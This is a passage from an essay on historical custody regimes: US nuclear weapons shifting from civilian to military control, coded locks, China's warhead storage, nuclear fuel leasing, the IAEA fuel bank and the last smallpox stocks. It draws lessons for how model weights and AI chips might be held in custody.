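In June 1950 Truman gave the armed forces 90 non-nuclear assemblies for training. After the Korean War began later that month, he sent more to Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers, so that in a crisis only the capsules would have to be flown out. In April 1951 he approved the transfer of a small number of capsules to the Air Force, which took them to Guam. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, heard about the transfer request indirectly and telephoned the White House. Truman had made up his mind by the time they met.

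Dean regarded this as the end of civilian responsibility for part of the war reserve, according to a commission summary that the White House aide Sam Belk passed on in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961). At least one other commissioner thought the commission's custody was already "an empty concept".

In September 1952 Truman approved a general rule giving the military custody of all weapons overseas and as many at home as readiness required, while the commission kept the rest. Since the military judged readiness, the rule set no real limit on how many weapons it could hold at home. Eisenhower released capsules in June 1953 to match the assemblies already abroad, and requests up to October 1954 would have put about half the stockpile in military hands.

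### Commission custodians on military bases

In August 1955 Eisenhower tried to divide custody by explosive power. Weapons above 600 kilotons, about forty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, would stay in the commission's custody even on a bomber base or a warship. The commission sent small detachments to live at the bases. They kept the capsules in locked rooms or compartments, and nobody could put a capsule in a bomb unless a commission custodian approved and was present.

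This arrangement caused trouble at once. If a base evacuated its aircraft because an attack seemed possible, the crews could take the bombs but not the capsules, so they had to land again before they could strike. Charles Wilson, the defense secretary, complained that the presence of a civilian custodian aboard an ammunition ship might reveal its cargo to a spy, however good the cover story. The commission also depended largely on military communications to reach its custodians. In a practice alert in June 1955, the handover procedures had already caused serious delays.

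Officials removed these difficulties by weakening the separation. From the spring of 1956, any of several senior commanders could declare a defence emergency, and the custodians would then hand over every finished weapon without further word from the president. In June 1956 the commission agreed to let military officers act as its custodians on ships and in transit, and early in 1957 it extended this to all dispersed sites. The commanding officer of a bomber base thus became the commission's custodian of the bombs his own crews would drop, so the separation still existed on paper but seems unlikely to have been able to prevent anything.

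Eisenhower also delegated some of the president's authority to use nuclear weapons, which neither side had challenged in 1948. He approved in advance their use to defend American airspace, and from 1957 he let commanders in the field use them in certain other situations without asking him.

In February 1959 President Eisenhower transferred all dispersed weapons to the Defense Department, whatever their size. The Pentagon's history has a table of custody for these years, but the released copy shows only the totals, which rose from 169 weapons in 1949 to 12,305 in 1959. The split between civilian and military custody can be roughly estimated from other figures in the history and from those of Wellerstein and Belk.

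| | Total stockpile | Commission's share | Military's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 169 | All | None, apart from short loans for training |
| Early 1953 | About 1,000 | Nearly all | A few dozen weapons |
| 1959 | 12,305 | About 18% | About 82% |
| 1961 | About 18,000 | Less than 10% | More than 90% |
| 1966 | About 30,000 | About 6% | About 94% |
| 1967 | Over 30,000 | None | All |

The commission held roughly twice as many weapons in 1959 as in early 1953, but it lost its dominant position because most of the new weapons went straight to the military. A custodian that counted only the weapons it held might not have noticed how little of the stockpile it still controlled.

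The commission made one late attempt to resist. Early in 1961 its acting chairman delayed Eisenhower's last transfer order so that President Kennedy could review it, partly because the commission thought civilian control was eroding. Roswell Gilpatrick, the deputy defense secretary, wrote to Kennedy that he disagreed. Kennedy approved the order in May, except for additional weapons meant for allied forces.

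Five years later the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving up the rest. The commission still had custody of about 1,800 weapons, all at eight military-run storage sites. Handing them over would cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year, or about $160 a weapon. President Johnson gave the order in February 1967. The government could easily have afforded to keep civilian custody if anyone had still thought it useful.

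### Why civilian custody wore away

By the Pentagon's account, speed was the main reason for the transfers. Missiles had cut the time for a decision from hours to minutes, too little to make use of a warhead in a civilian store. This explains the last transfers better than the early ones. In 1954, when the military was already asking for about half the stockpile, the United States relied mainly on bombers that took hours to reach their targets. The early argument was more about logistics. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the bombs near the bombers before a war began, because the Air Force would then need its transport aircraft for other things.

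The commission's job became harder as the stockpile grew. A few civilians could keep track of 169 bombs at a handful of sites, but there were eventually thousands of weapons at hundreds of places around the world. Military demand had no obvious limit. In hearings in 1956 and 1957, General Gavin told Congress that the Army alone needed 151,000 nuclear weapons.

The risk of surprise attack was another reason to spread the weapons out. The Joint Chiefs argued in 1955 that dispersal would leave the stockpile much less vulnerable, which is a good argument against any central store. But each new site was another place where somebody could steal a weapon, damage it or fire it without permission.

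Engineers also moved from bombs with separate capsules to "sealed-pit" designs, which had the nuclear material built in. The commission could no longer keep the nuclear material and release the rest of the weapon. Wellerstein warns against treating the new designs as an outside cause, since officials who cared most about civilian custody could have asked for designs that preserved it. He also finds that later commissioners fought less hard than Lilienthal had, and that no single decision caused the shift away from civilian custody.

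That seems right, and it is the part of this history that should most worry a custodian of AI models. The users of a model kept in a vault will always have a reasonable request for one more copy closer to where they work, and each of the transfers from 1950 to 1959 met a reasonable request of this kind.

### Custodial detachments and coded locks

The same problem was sharper with America's allies. From 1957 the United States planned to supply nuclear warheads for aircraft and missiles that other NATO countries would operate. American law did not let a foreign government possess an American nuclear weapon, so small US units called custodial detachments stayed with the warheads. NATO's military headquarters defined custody as enough control that it would take "an act of force" to get a weapon without permission, but did not specify how much force.

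For slower weapons, such as the Honest John battlefield rocket, the procedure was fairly strict:

1. In peacetime the Americans kept the warhead in storage, away from the rocket.
2. In an alert, the senior American commander could allow the crew to mount the warhead.
3. An American custodian still held back the capsule or, in a sealed weapon, the arming plug, without which it could not explode.
4. The custodian inserted the missing part only after receiving and authenticating an order to fire.

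The Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missile had to be ready sooner, so some missiles stood on their launchers with warheads attached. The Americans kept the arming plug and the rocket's igniters, and controlled the firing console. The missile also required custodians in the United States, where state National Guard units ran more than half of the active air defences. Guardsmen were not Defense Department employees, so in early 1969 a federal detachment at each of their sites still controlled access to the arming plug.

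Removing a part from the longer-range Thor and Jupiter missiles would have taken too long, so control depended largely on a launch panel with two keys, one for an allied officer and one for an American.

American custody was weakest over bombs loaded on allied fighter aircraft. By early 1960 NATO's supreme commander had allowed allied squadrons he considered capable to keep two aircraft each on fifteen-minute alert, loaded with American bombs. Congressman Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the programme, accepted that a bomb on a parked aircraft was almost as secure as one in a guarded bunker, but said the United States lost possession once the aircraft took off. Senator Clinton Anderson thought the United States no longer had exclusive custody even while the aircraft was parked.

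Holifield led a group from the committee to inspect the European bases in late 1960. In its report, the group accused the Defense Department of ignoring the intent of the law and recommended a permissive action link on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe. This is a coded lock built into the weapon or its launch system. Whoever has the weapon cannot arm it without a code held by someone further up the chain of command. The government's plan for fiscal 1965 called for locks on the weapons assigned to NATO forces in continental Europe as soon as practicable, starting with those on quick alert. The United States had more than 5,900 nuclear weapons in Western Europe by May 1965.

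The lock separated possession of a bomb from the authority to use it more cleanly than a civilian custodian had. A soldier could have the bomb in his hands and still be unable to set it off. The lock also reduced readiness only slightly, provided that the code arrived with the order to fire.

An OpEdNews account of the US nuclear presence abroad describes a disagreement between two American officials, Stern and Pender, over how much locks on the warheads would solve. Stern believed that locks would safeguard custody. Pender objected that a lock could not stop anyone from seizing a weapon, though he agreed that it would probably remove the main reason for trying. Pender was right that locks don't prevent seizure, and a stolen warhead with a good lock still contains bomb material that a government with skilled engineers might be able to use. A lock also doesn't protect against a commander who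 already has the code.

Licences built into AI chips and the split keys proposed for model weights would work roughly like the locks on warheads. Locking AI would be harder, because a warhead can deter an enemy for decades while locked, but a chip or a model is useful only while it is running. Its lock would have to keep opening, which would give thieves more opportunities and ordinary faults more chances to stop legitimate work.

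### How China stores its warheads

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. Nearly all are thought to be stored separately from the missiles, aircraft and submarines that would deliver them.

*China's Centralized Warhead Storage* (Lewis, 2010) quotes a 2010 study in which the researcher Mark Stokes described the system. The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, controlled the warheads through an organisation separate from the missile bases and launch brigades. That organisation also appeared to look after any warheads meant for the navy and air force.

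The central organisation is now called Base 67 and has its headquarters in Baoji, Shaanxi province. According to a table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), it runs a nearby underground store and smaller sites in the area of each regional missile base. The central store is in the Qinling mountains, deep enough to withstand some attacks.

China has six regional missile bases, each with six to eight brigades. Kristensen and colleagues, drawing partly on a 2026 study by Bruzzese, describe how a warhead would get from storage to a missile. Each base has an "equipment inspection" unit that stores, manages and transports the warheads assigned to its brigades. The unit coordinates transfers with the base's logistics regiment, which may ship warheads by road or rail. Specialists at the regional base probably attach the warheads for most brigades, but at the three new silo fields the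 brigades' own people probably do it on site.

Such a move would fit into a six-stage alert sequence that analysts have reconstructed. The missile bases start at ordinary readiness, speed up their preparations in the second stage, and go to maximum readiness in the third. In the fourth, designated base commanders receive authority to launch once a formal order arrives. In the fifth, a preparatory order sets the time and sends mobile launchers to their positions. In the sixth, the Central Military Commission gives the order to fire.

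China's warhead custodian, Base 67, is less separate from the forces that would fire the warheads than the American commission was. It belongs to the Rocket Force, which also runs the missile brigades. The arrangement can stop a reckless brigade commander, who would have a missile but no warhead. It does not protect against a decision by the top leadership, and presumably was never meant to.

It also depends on the honesty of the Rocket Force, which has been in doubt for several years. In July 2023 the leadership removed the force's commander and political commissar after a corruption investigation and replaced them with generals from the navy and the air force. American intelligence reported in early 2024 that the lids on some silos would not open properly for a launch. Satellite photographs from that spring show covers over more than 30 silos at one field, probably for repairs.

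Kristensen and colleagues think President Xi Jinping's purges make it unlikely that he would hand warheads to the launch units in normal times. That is plausible, but Rocket Force officers also have custody of the stored warheads. Central storage reduces the number of people Xi has to trust, but it doesn't help him tell which of them are trustworthy.

### What the new silos may change

Since 2020 China has been building 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles in its northern deserts: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. An enemy knows where a silo is and can aim at it, so China may have to launch the missile inside within minutes of a warning. If the warhead is stored in the Qinling mountains, there would not be enough time to bring it to the silo and fit it.

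The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards launching on warning of an attack. It reported in 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles, and it expects the country to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030, many of them at higher readiness. In a November 2021 exercise, a Chinese missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of an evacuation. It is unclear from the report of the exercise whether the battalion had nuclear or conventional missiles.

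None of this shows that there are warheads in the silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched photographs from several commercial satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading, although a satellite can easily miss a short operation. A missile in a silo may also carry no nuclear warhead. China kept older silo-based missiles unarmed for decades, intending to arm them in a crisis, and it could do the same with the new ones.

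The warhead count provides some indirect evidence that warheads may have left storage. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's figure of just over 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. If all of those were on missiles, about a quarter of the stockpile would have left storage. But this reasoning starts from the Pentagon's figure, so it cannot confirm it, and warheads built for the silos may still be in storage. American forecasts of China's arsenal have also been far too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was still in the low 200s.

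China may be planning to store some warheads closer to its missiles. It is building underground facilities at some of its newer missile sites, and Kristensen and colleagues think these could hold warheads. A store a few kilometres from the silos would still keep warheads and missiles apart, but it would cut the delay from perhaps a day to an hour or so. It would also put more of the stockpile outside the central store. Even with one warhead per missile, filling all 320 silos would take more than half of today's stockpile.

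Submarines are harder to reconcile with central storage, because a boat on patrol cannot go back for its warheads. Some American officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that Chinese missile submarines already carry warheads on patrol, but nobody has confirmed this.

### Speed, exposure and unauthorised use

The table compares China's system with the American one at its most and least centralised.

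| | United States, late 1940s | United States, late 1960s | China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper | Civilian commission, with military staff | The armed forces | A separate base within the Rocket Force |
| Time to make a weapon ready | Weeks in 1947, less after training | Minutes for weapons on alert | Probably hours or days for most warheads |
| Exposure to one attack | A few storage sites, far from any enemy base | Hundreds of sites, so no single attack could destroy most weapons | One main store and several regional ones |
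| Main barrier to unauthorised use | The crews have no complete bombs | Chain of command, with coded locks on weapons in Europe | Most launch units have no warheads |

The Chinese times are estimates. Baoji is about 1,500 kilometres from the Hami silo field in a straight line, so a train averaging 60 kilometres an hour would need at least a day to get there, and attaching the warheads to missiles would take more time. A regional store would be much closer. Kristensen and colleagues point out that a nuclear attack on China would probably follow weeks of tension or a conventional war, which would give the warheads time to arrive. They also argue that no enemy could find all the launchers hidden in tunnels across China's mountains.

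That second argument holds only after the warheads have been distributed. Until then, hundreds of well-hidden launchers depend on a few stores, and an early enough strike on those stores could leave China with many missiles but few warheads. Moving the warheads out in time is also risky, because an enemy that saw the trains might think China was preparing to attack and decide to strike first. The American system of the late 1960s avoided this problem because most of its warheads were already where they needed to be.

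Storing warheads far from their missiles probably prevents unauthorised use better than a coded lock does. A rogue officer who obtains the code can act within minutes, alone or nearly so. If the warhead is in another province, he needs help from the storekeepers, the transport regiment and the technicians, and any of them might report him while the warhead is still on the road. China's leaders can keep warheads and missiles apart as long as they expect some warning of an attack. If they come to fear a surprise strike more than they distrust their own officers, they will have the same reason to move the warheads forward that Truman and Eisenhower had.

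## Nuclear fuel under common ownership

The Atomic Energy Commission gave up its bombs through a series of exceptions, but until 1964 it also had a monopoly on nuclear fuel. The US government owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, including the fuel in private power stations, and the commission leased it out. An international body would have done the same worldwide under the failed plan of 1946. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) still has a form of public ownership, and since 2019 the IAEA has owned a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan.

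### Renting uranium

Under the American laws collected in *AEA1946 and Amendments 1975*, companies had very few rights over the nuclear fuel they used. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all fissionable material the property of the Atomic Energy Commission and provided compensation for anyone who had owned some. The commission could let a company possess the material but not own it. The Act of 1954 kept this rule, so plutonium made in a private reactor belonged to the government, which paid the operator a "fair price" for producing it.

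The commission could distribute material for research, medical treatment and licensed industrial use, but no user could have enough to build a bomb. Under the 1946 Act, it had to recall material from anyone who broke its safety standards or used it in a way their application had not disclosed, even if that use was not dangerous.

The commission's Gerety (1964) explained in *AEC Contractual Arrangements for Handling Special Nuclear Material* that companies got fuel for their commercial business under a standard lease. The standard leases all expired on 30 June 1963. The commission's leasing officer, McAlduff (1963), recalled in *Discussion of the New Special Nuclear Material Lease Agreement* that his staff were still working on the replacement at the last moment.

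The World and Japan Database's *Lease Agreement for Special Nuclear Material* (1970), a later lease to the Japanese government, shows how such an arrangement worked, although the domestic form may have differed. The commission opened an account for the lessee, entered the value of the fuel and charged a yearly percentage on each day's balance. If the fuel were worth $10 million and the rate were 5%, the lessee would owe about $1,370 a day. If it used up $2 million worth and paid for it, the charge would fall to about $1,096 a day.

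The lessee had to pay for any material it consumed or could not account for, even if it was not at fault. It received title to destroyed or lost material once it had paid for it. It had to count its stock at least once a year, keep records of where the material was and let the commission's staff inspect. If it mixed leased uranium with other uranium and the owners did not agree within 120 days on how to divide the mixture, it generally had to buy the leased part.

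The commission had to give Japan 180 days' notice before raising the price of the material and 30 days' notice before raising the rental rate. It could end the lease if Japan broke the terms and did not correct the breach within 30 days, and the lease would expire automatically if the wider nuclear agreement between the two countries ended.

### Why the United States stopped

President Johnson signed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act on 26 August 1964. He called compulsory government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" (Johnson 1964, *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*). The commission itself had proposed the bill, and industry supported it.

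Cost was a large part of the case. The Atomic Energy Commission's annual report for 1964, *The Atomic Energy Program*, estimated that the government might otherwise have had $3 billion or $4 billion tied up in reactor fuel by 1980. Power companies would now have to finance the fuel themselves, which the commission expected to add 0.2 to 0.4 mills (tenths of a cent) to the cost of a kilowatt-hour. A plant the size of Oyster Creek in New Jersey, then planned at 515,000 kilowatts, would pay an extra $0.7 million to $1.4 million a year if it ran 80% of the time.

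The change to private ownership took nine years. Companies could own fuel as soon as Johnson signed the Act. From 1969 the commission could enrich a customer's own uranium for a fee, and after 1970 it could no longer lease new fuel to power stations. By 30 June 1973, operators had to buy the fuel they were still leasing or return it.

The government gave up very little control. Nobody could own or possess the material without a licence, and the commission still owned the plants that enriched uranium. The Act also let the commission requisition fissile material inside the country, with compensation, a power it had not needed while the government owned the material. Public ownership had made it simpler to take fuel back, but the government evidently thought that licensing and owning the enrichment plants gave it enough control.

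### Europe's nearly empty title

Six European countries argued about who should own fissile material while negotiating the Euratom Treaty between 1955 and 1957. France wanted Euratom to own the material and be its only supplier. According to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, France argued that a monopoly would best guarantee everyone access without discrimination and make controls effective. France also hoped the monopoly would give Euratom influence in nuclear affairs comparable to that of the United States or the Soviet Union.

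The treaty's *Provisions for the Encouragement of Progress in the Field of Nuclear Energy* gave France much of what it wanted, at least on paper. Article 86 makes special fissile materials, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community if they come under its safeguards. Article 87 then gives whoever properly holds them an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to safeguards, health and safety rules and the Supply Agency's option to buy. A European power company can therefore use up the Community's fuel without returning it and has every right over it that the treaty does not take away, whereas an American licensee had only the rights its licence defined.

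The Euratom Supply Agency, which began work in June 1960, looks much more powerful. Article 52, which EUR-Lex's *Article 52* (2016) lists as still in force, requires equal access to supplies and forbids practices meant to privilege some users. It also gives the Agency the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for ores and nuclear materials from inside or outside the Community. Under Article 60, also in the *Provisions*, users regularly tell the Agency how much material they need, what they will use it for and what price terms they want. Read literally, these articles make the Agency the only buyer in the market.

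In practice, users can negotiate their own contracts and send them to the Euratom Supply Agency to conclude. The Agency's rules, amended in 1975, give it ten working days to decide, according to the *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (European Commission, 1994). For small quantities and for services such as processing, the Agency only acknowledges a notification, but the treaty itself allows these exceptions.

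The Agency can still refuse a contract. The 1994 decision concerned KLE, a German nuclear power company, which had submitted a contract for 400 tonnes of uranium. KLE complained that the Agency had missed its ten-day deadline and asked the Commission to order it to conclude the contract. KLE also objected to the Agency attaching conditions to its signature. According to passages on the legal site LawPlayer, KLE argued that the Agency could have refused imports, built up emergency stocks or encouraged prospecting instead. The Commission defended the Agency's approach, saying it examined contracts case by case and did not impose a rigid quota on everyone. Practice has therefore moved a long way from the treaty on who finds the seller and negotiates the price, but much less on who can block the deal.

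Public title to nuclear fuel has probably lasted in Europe because it requires little of the Community. Users buy their own fuel, so the Community does not have to finance an expensive stock.

### A reserve that nobody has used

The IAEA's fuel bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which most power reactors burn and which is not enriched enough for a bomb. It is stored as uranium hexafluoride, which a manufacturer has to turn into fuel. *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений* (Вологодская, 2026) describes a 900-square-metre store with 60 containers, which hold enough uranium for one full load of a 1,000-megawatt reactor. The IAEA says this could power a large city for three years.

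Donors initially pledged $150 million to build the bank and run it until 2036. The investor Warren Buffett offered the first $50 million in 2006 through the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, on condition that governments added $100 million. *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, lists $49.54 million from the United States, about $32 million from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, $5 million from Norway and $400,000 from Kazakhstan. With Buffett's $50 million, these contributions total about $157 million, slightly more than the initial pledge.

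A country can buy from the bank only if:

- exceptional circumstances have interrupted the supply to one of its nuclear power plants
- it cannot get fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way
- it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA in force
- the IAEA's Board of Governors is not considering any safeguards problem there

The buyer must use the uranium only for power-reactor fuel and promise not to divert it to military purposes.

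The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that no country had requested fuel from the bank when the plant's operator spoke to the press one August. All 60 containers were still in storage in January 2026. The lack of requests does not mean the bank has failed, since its rules require it not to distort the commercial market and an insurer can go years without a claim. But nobody has tested how quickly the IAEA would approve a request during a political dispute.

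NTI's *Sam Nunn Lauds Kazakhstan's Commitment to Nonproliferation at LEU Bank Signing Ceremony* called the planned bank the first that no individual country would control. No country owns the uranium or decides when to release it, but the IAEA, which owns it, keeps it at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the Kazakh city of Oskemen, and the plant's operator is responsible for guarding it. Kazakhstan is also landlocked, so the IAEA had to negotiate transit agreements with Russia and China. Buyers can also turn to similar reserves in Russia and the United States, though a single government controls each one.

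In May 2026 Kazakhstan was willing to take Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium if Tehran and Washington reached a deal, Dawn reported in *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran's uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026). According to Al Bayan's article, the fuel bank has no legal basis for accepting this material, about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, and storing it would need a separate legal framework, new facilities and more money.

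### Why countries without enrichment plants were suspicious

Many countries without enrichment plants believe that their right to civilian nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty includes enrichment. They feared that once a guaranteed fuel supply existed, countries that already had enrichment plants would treat anyone else's plans to build one as a sign of bad intentions. Supporters of the bank gave them some reason for this fear. Al Bayan reports that Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, considered the bank valuable because such countries would find it awkward to explain why they should build a costly enrichment plant when fuel was available anyway.

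They also worried about who would decide which countries could use the reserve. Governments sit on the IAEA's board, so a country's rivals can help keep a safeguards question open. A country accused of seeking a bomb is among those most likely to lose their ordinary suppliers and least likely to qualify for the reserve. Earlier supply promises had not always held. The United States agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station, then stopped after India's nuclear test of 1974 and a stricter American law of 1978.

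The reserve is also small. A country with six 1,000-megawatt reactors, each replacing a third of its fuel every year, would use up the reserve in six months.

The IAEA answers that the fuel bank is consistent with its members' right to develop nuclear energy, and a country does not have to give up enrichment to receive fuel from the bank. The bank therefore poses little threat to countries that distrust it, but a country can also rely on it and still build an enrichment plant.

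| | US leasing before 1964 | Euratom | IAEA fuel bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | The US government | The Community | The IAEA |
| Possession | The company | The power company | The Ulba plant in Kazakhstan |
| Use authority | The company, for the purpose it had disclosed | The holder, within safeguards and safety rules | The IAEA, until it sells the fuel |
| Who pays for the stock | The government, which charges rent | Users | Donors, then any country that buys |
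| Owner's main power | Recalling the fuel | Refusing a supply contract | Refusing to release fuel |

### Leased chips and guaranteed computing

A government could lease out AI chips on much the same terms as the commission leased uranium. It would buy the chips, charge companies a percentage of the chips' value, count them every year and take back any that a company used for something it had not disclosed. The companies would keep the chips in their own buildings, unlike customers who rent from a cloud provider. Recalling leased chips would be simpler than taking privately owned ones by eminent domain.

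Money would be a much bigger obstacle than it was for uranium. The $3 billion or $4 billion that helped end American leasing would be roughly $30 billion to $40 billion today. At the mid-2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the 20 million H100-equivalents bought worldwide by the end of 2025 would cost about $625 billion, and a chip loses its value within a few years. A title like Euratom's would avoid this bill because companies would still pay for their chips. But the useful part of that title would be the power to approve each purchase, which a government can have through licensing without owning the chips.

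A state that handed its chips to a foreign custodian would want a guaranteed supply of computing in return, just as a state without an enrichment plant wants a guaranteed supply of fuel. Fuel is easier to guarantee. The uranium in Kazakhstan is still usable after seven years in its containers, whereas AI chips bought in 2019 and left in a warehouse would be nearly worthless by now. The custodian would have to guarantee a share of working, up-to-date chips, which would require either other users to make room at short notice or somebody to pay for idle capacity.

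Losing access to chips would also do harm much sooner than losing a fuel supply. A reactor that loses its supplier can often run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, which leaves time to apply to the IAEA and have replacement fuel shipped. A customer who uses chips over a network loses access as soon as somebody cuts the connection. Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to two models within hours in June 2026, and an appeal to an international board would not have helped them that day. States would therefore probably want their guaranteed capacity spread over several host countries, or insist on keeping some chips at home, which would defeat part of the purpose of central custody.

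The conditions of release would also be harder to write for chips than for nuclear fuel. The IAEA has to judge whether a country is keeping its safeguards agreement, but it does not have to approve what each reactor's electricity is used for. A chip custodian enforcing limits on training would have to judge individual computing jobs. If it refused one, the state and the custodian could disagree over whether the refusal broke the supply guarantee or simply enforced the rules. They would need to agree beforehand which refusals break the guarantee and who settles disputes.

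## The last smallpox virus stocks

A laboratory with one vial of smallpox virus can grow many more, and counting the vials held elsewhere would not reveal it. Model weights can be copied in a similar way, but uranium and warheads can't, so the last smallpox stocks are the closest precedent for holding weights in central custody.

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). The World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up vaccination in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. After that, the only known smallpox virus (variola) was in laboratories.

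### From 75 laboratories to two

Some laboratories had kept the virus casually. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988) describes two virologists who put a patient's scabs in an envelope in a cupboard in 1954 and tested one each year to see whether the virus was still alive. In 1976 WHO began trying to reduce the number of laboratories that held the virus, but it could only ask them to give it up.

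In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox from a research laboratory in her building and died. Her mother also fell ill but survived. In *Evaluation of smallpox vaccination policy*, Arita and Breman (1979) warned that the virus stocks in at least 12 laboratories were "a real danger" to eradication. WHO wanted no more than four laboratories to hold stocks by 1980.

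| Date | Known holders | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 75 | WHO had not yet begun its effort |
| 1978 | At least 12 | The Birmingham infections |
| April 1979 | 8, in 7 countries | WHO met officials and scientists from all of them |
| December 1979 | 7 | WHO's experts recommended a limit of four |
| End of 1981 | 4 | Only South Africa, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were left |
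| September 1982 | 3 | Britain sent its stock to the United States |
| December 1983 | 2 | South Africa destroyed its stock |

Most laboratories had probably given up their virus before the Birmingham accident. The accident and the cost of meeting WHO's stricter safety standards helped persuade the rest. The American and Soviet centres each needed more than three years to build and test new laboratories, which would have made little sense for an institute that hardly used its virus.

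South Africa was among the last to agree. It was politically isolated and feared that without the virus it could not diagnose a suspected case. Keith Dumbell, a virologist who advised WHO, offered the country cloned fragments of the virus's DNA, which were useful for diagnosis but could not cause an infection. The government then sterilised its 177 vials while he watched. Thirty years later it destroyed the fragments too.

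Other countries sent their virus stocks abroad. Japan sent its stocks to the United States while it was building a new laboratory. Third World Network, a campaign group, notes that the transfer was called temporary but that the stocks do not appear to have gone back. A government asked to deposit something with a foreign custodian might want clearer terms for its return.

### Inspectors every two years

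The American custodian is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The Soviet one was an institute in Moscow, but in 1994 Russia moved the virus to VECTOR, a research centre near Novosibirsk in Siberia. The Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) counted about 450 samples in Atlanta and 120 at VECTOR.

WHO inspects both sites but has custody of neither. In its report on Atlanta, WHO (2017) stated that the CDC remained responsible for safe storage and that the inspection gave WHO no responsibility for it.

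In a 2007 resolution, the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, required inspections every two years. According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, independent experts usually inspect a laboratory after it has shut down and decontaminated its rooms for annual maintenance, because they can then enter areas that are hard to reach when staff are handling live virus. WHO publishes the reports with sensitive details removed. The latest report on Atlanta, from WHO (2026), found nothing that needed immediate correction but called for a plan for further improvements.

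The inspection timetable has slipped badly at least once. Inspectors left VECTOR on 2 February 2019 and did not return until 2 October 2023, four years and eight months later. The COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine both began in that period. In September 2019, a gas cylinder exploded at VECTOR, starting a fire and injuring one person. Fierce Biotech's *Blast rocks Russian lab that stores smallpox virus* reports that VECTOR said the room was under repair and held no dangerous material. That may well be true, but WHO's list shows no inspection of the site for the next four years.

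The CDC in Atlanta had a smaller problem in April 2021, when a storage freezer failed. Staff moved the samples to another freezer until August and told WHO in writing, according to *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus smallpox collection*.

Scientists at either site need WHO's permission to work with live virus. An advisory committee with members from every WHO region assesses their proposals, and WHO's staff then approve or reject them. They approved ten continuing projects in 2018. By 2005 the committee had endorsed genetic-engineering experiments on the virus, but WHO's director-general reversed the decision after governments and campaigners protested.

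WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) sets out the current rules. Nobody may genetically engineer the virus or try to make live virus from DNA, and no laboratory outside the two sites may hold more than 20% of its genome. These rules are recommendations, which WHO asks governments to write into national law, so outside the two sites they depend on each country's enforcement.

### The custodian with a weapons programme

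The Soviet Union looked like a good custodian. It had proposed worldwide eradication in 1958 and donated a great deal of vaccine. It was also one of three governments that kept the official text of the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

The Soviet Union broke that treaty on an enormous scale. It ran part of its secret programme through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that included VECTOR, according to Wikipedia's *State Research Center of Virology and Biotechnology VECTOR*. Protothema's *Gas explosion rips through Russian laboratory containing smallpox, Ebola & HIV viruses!* (2019) calls the site a centre of Soviet biological warfare work. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, wrote in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard* that the Soviet Union had stockpiled smallpox virus by the ton. Outsiders have never been able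 to confirm his figures, but President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the weapons programme had existed.

WHO inspectors had approved the Moscow laboratory for work with the virus in 1983. By Alibek's account, the weapons work went on at other sites, so the inspectors may have missed nothing in Moscow, and every vial there could have been in its proper place. Their task was to check whether the virus could escape from the official laboratory, but a state that wanted a weapon could grow more of the virus elsewhere.

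The official stock then moved to VECTOR, a former weapons site. This had some advantages, since foreign inspectors now visit regularly and VECTOR's scientists publish work on vaccines and drugs. But WHO had no way to take the virus from a country that had cheated, and the only other approved custodian was that country's main rival.

### Vials that nobody had declared

In mid-2014, scientists clearing out an old laboratory on the US National Institutes of Health campus near Washington found vials labelled "variola". The CDC thought they dated from the 1950s, according to Cleanroom Technology's *Laboratory staff at US government agency discover smallpox vials*. WHO later reported that six of the 16 suspect vials contained smallpox virus, all of it still able to grow. One of the strains was previously unknown. After studying the virus, the CDC destroyed it in front of WHO witnesses.

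For thirty years, governments had said that only two places in the world had smallpox virus. There was no sign of bad faith in this case, and the CDC could not have declared vials it did not know about. Grens writes in *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* that Congress and the FBI were among those that investigated.

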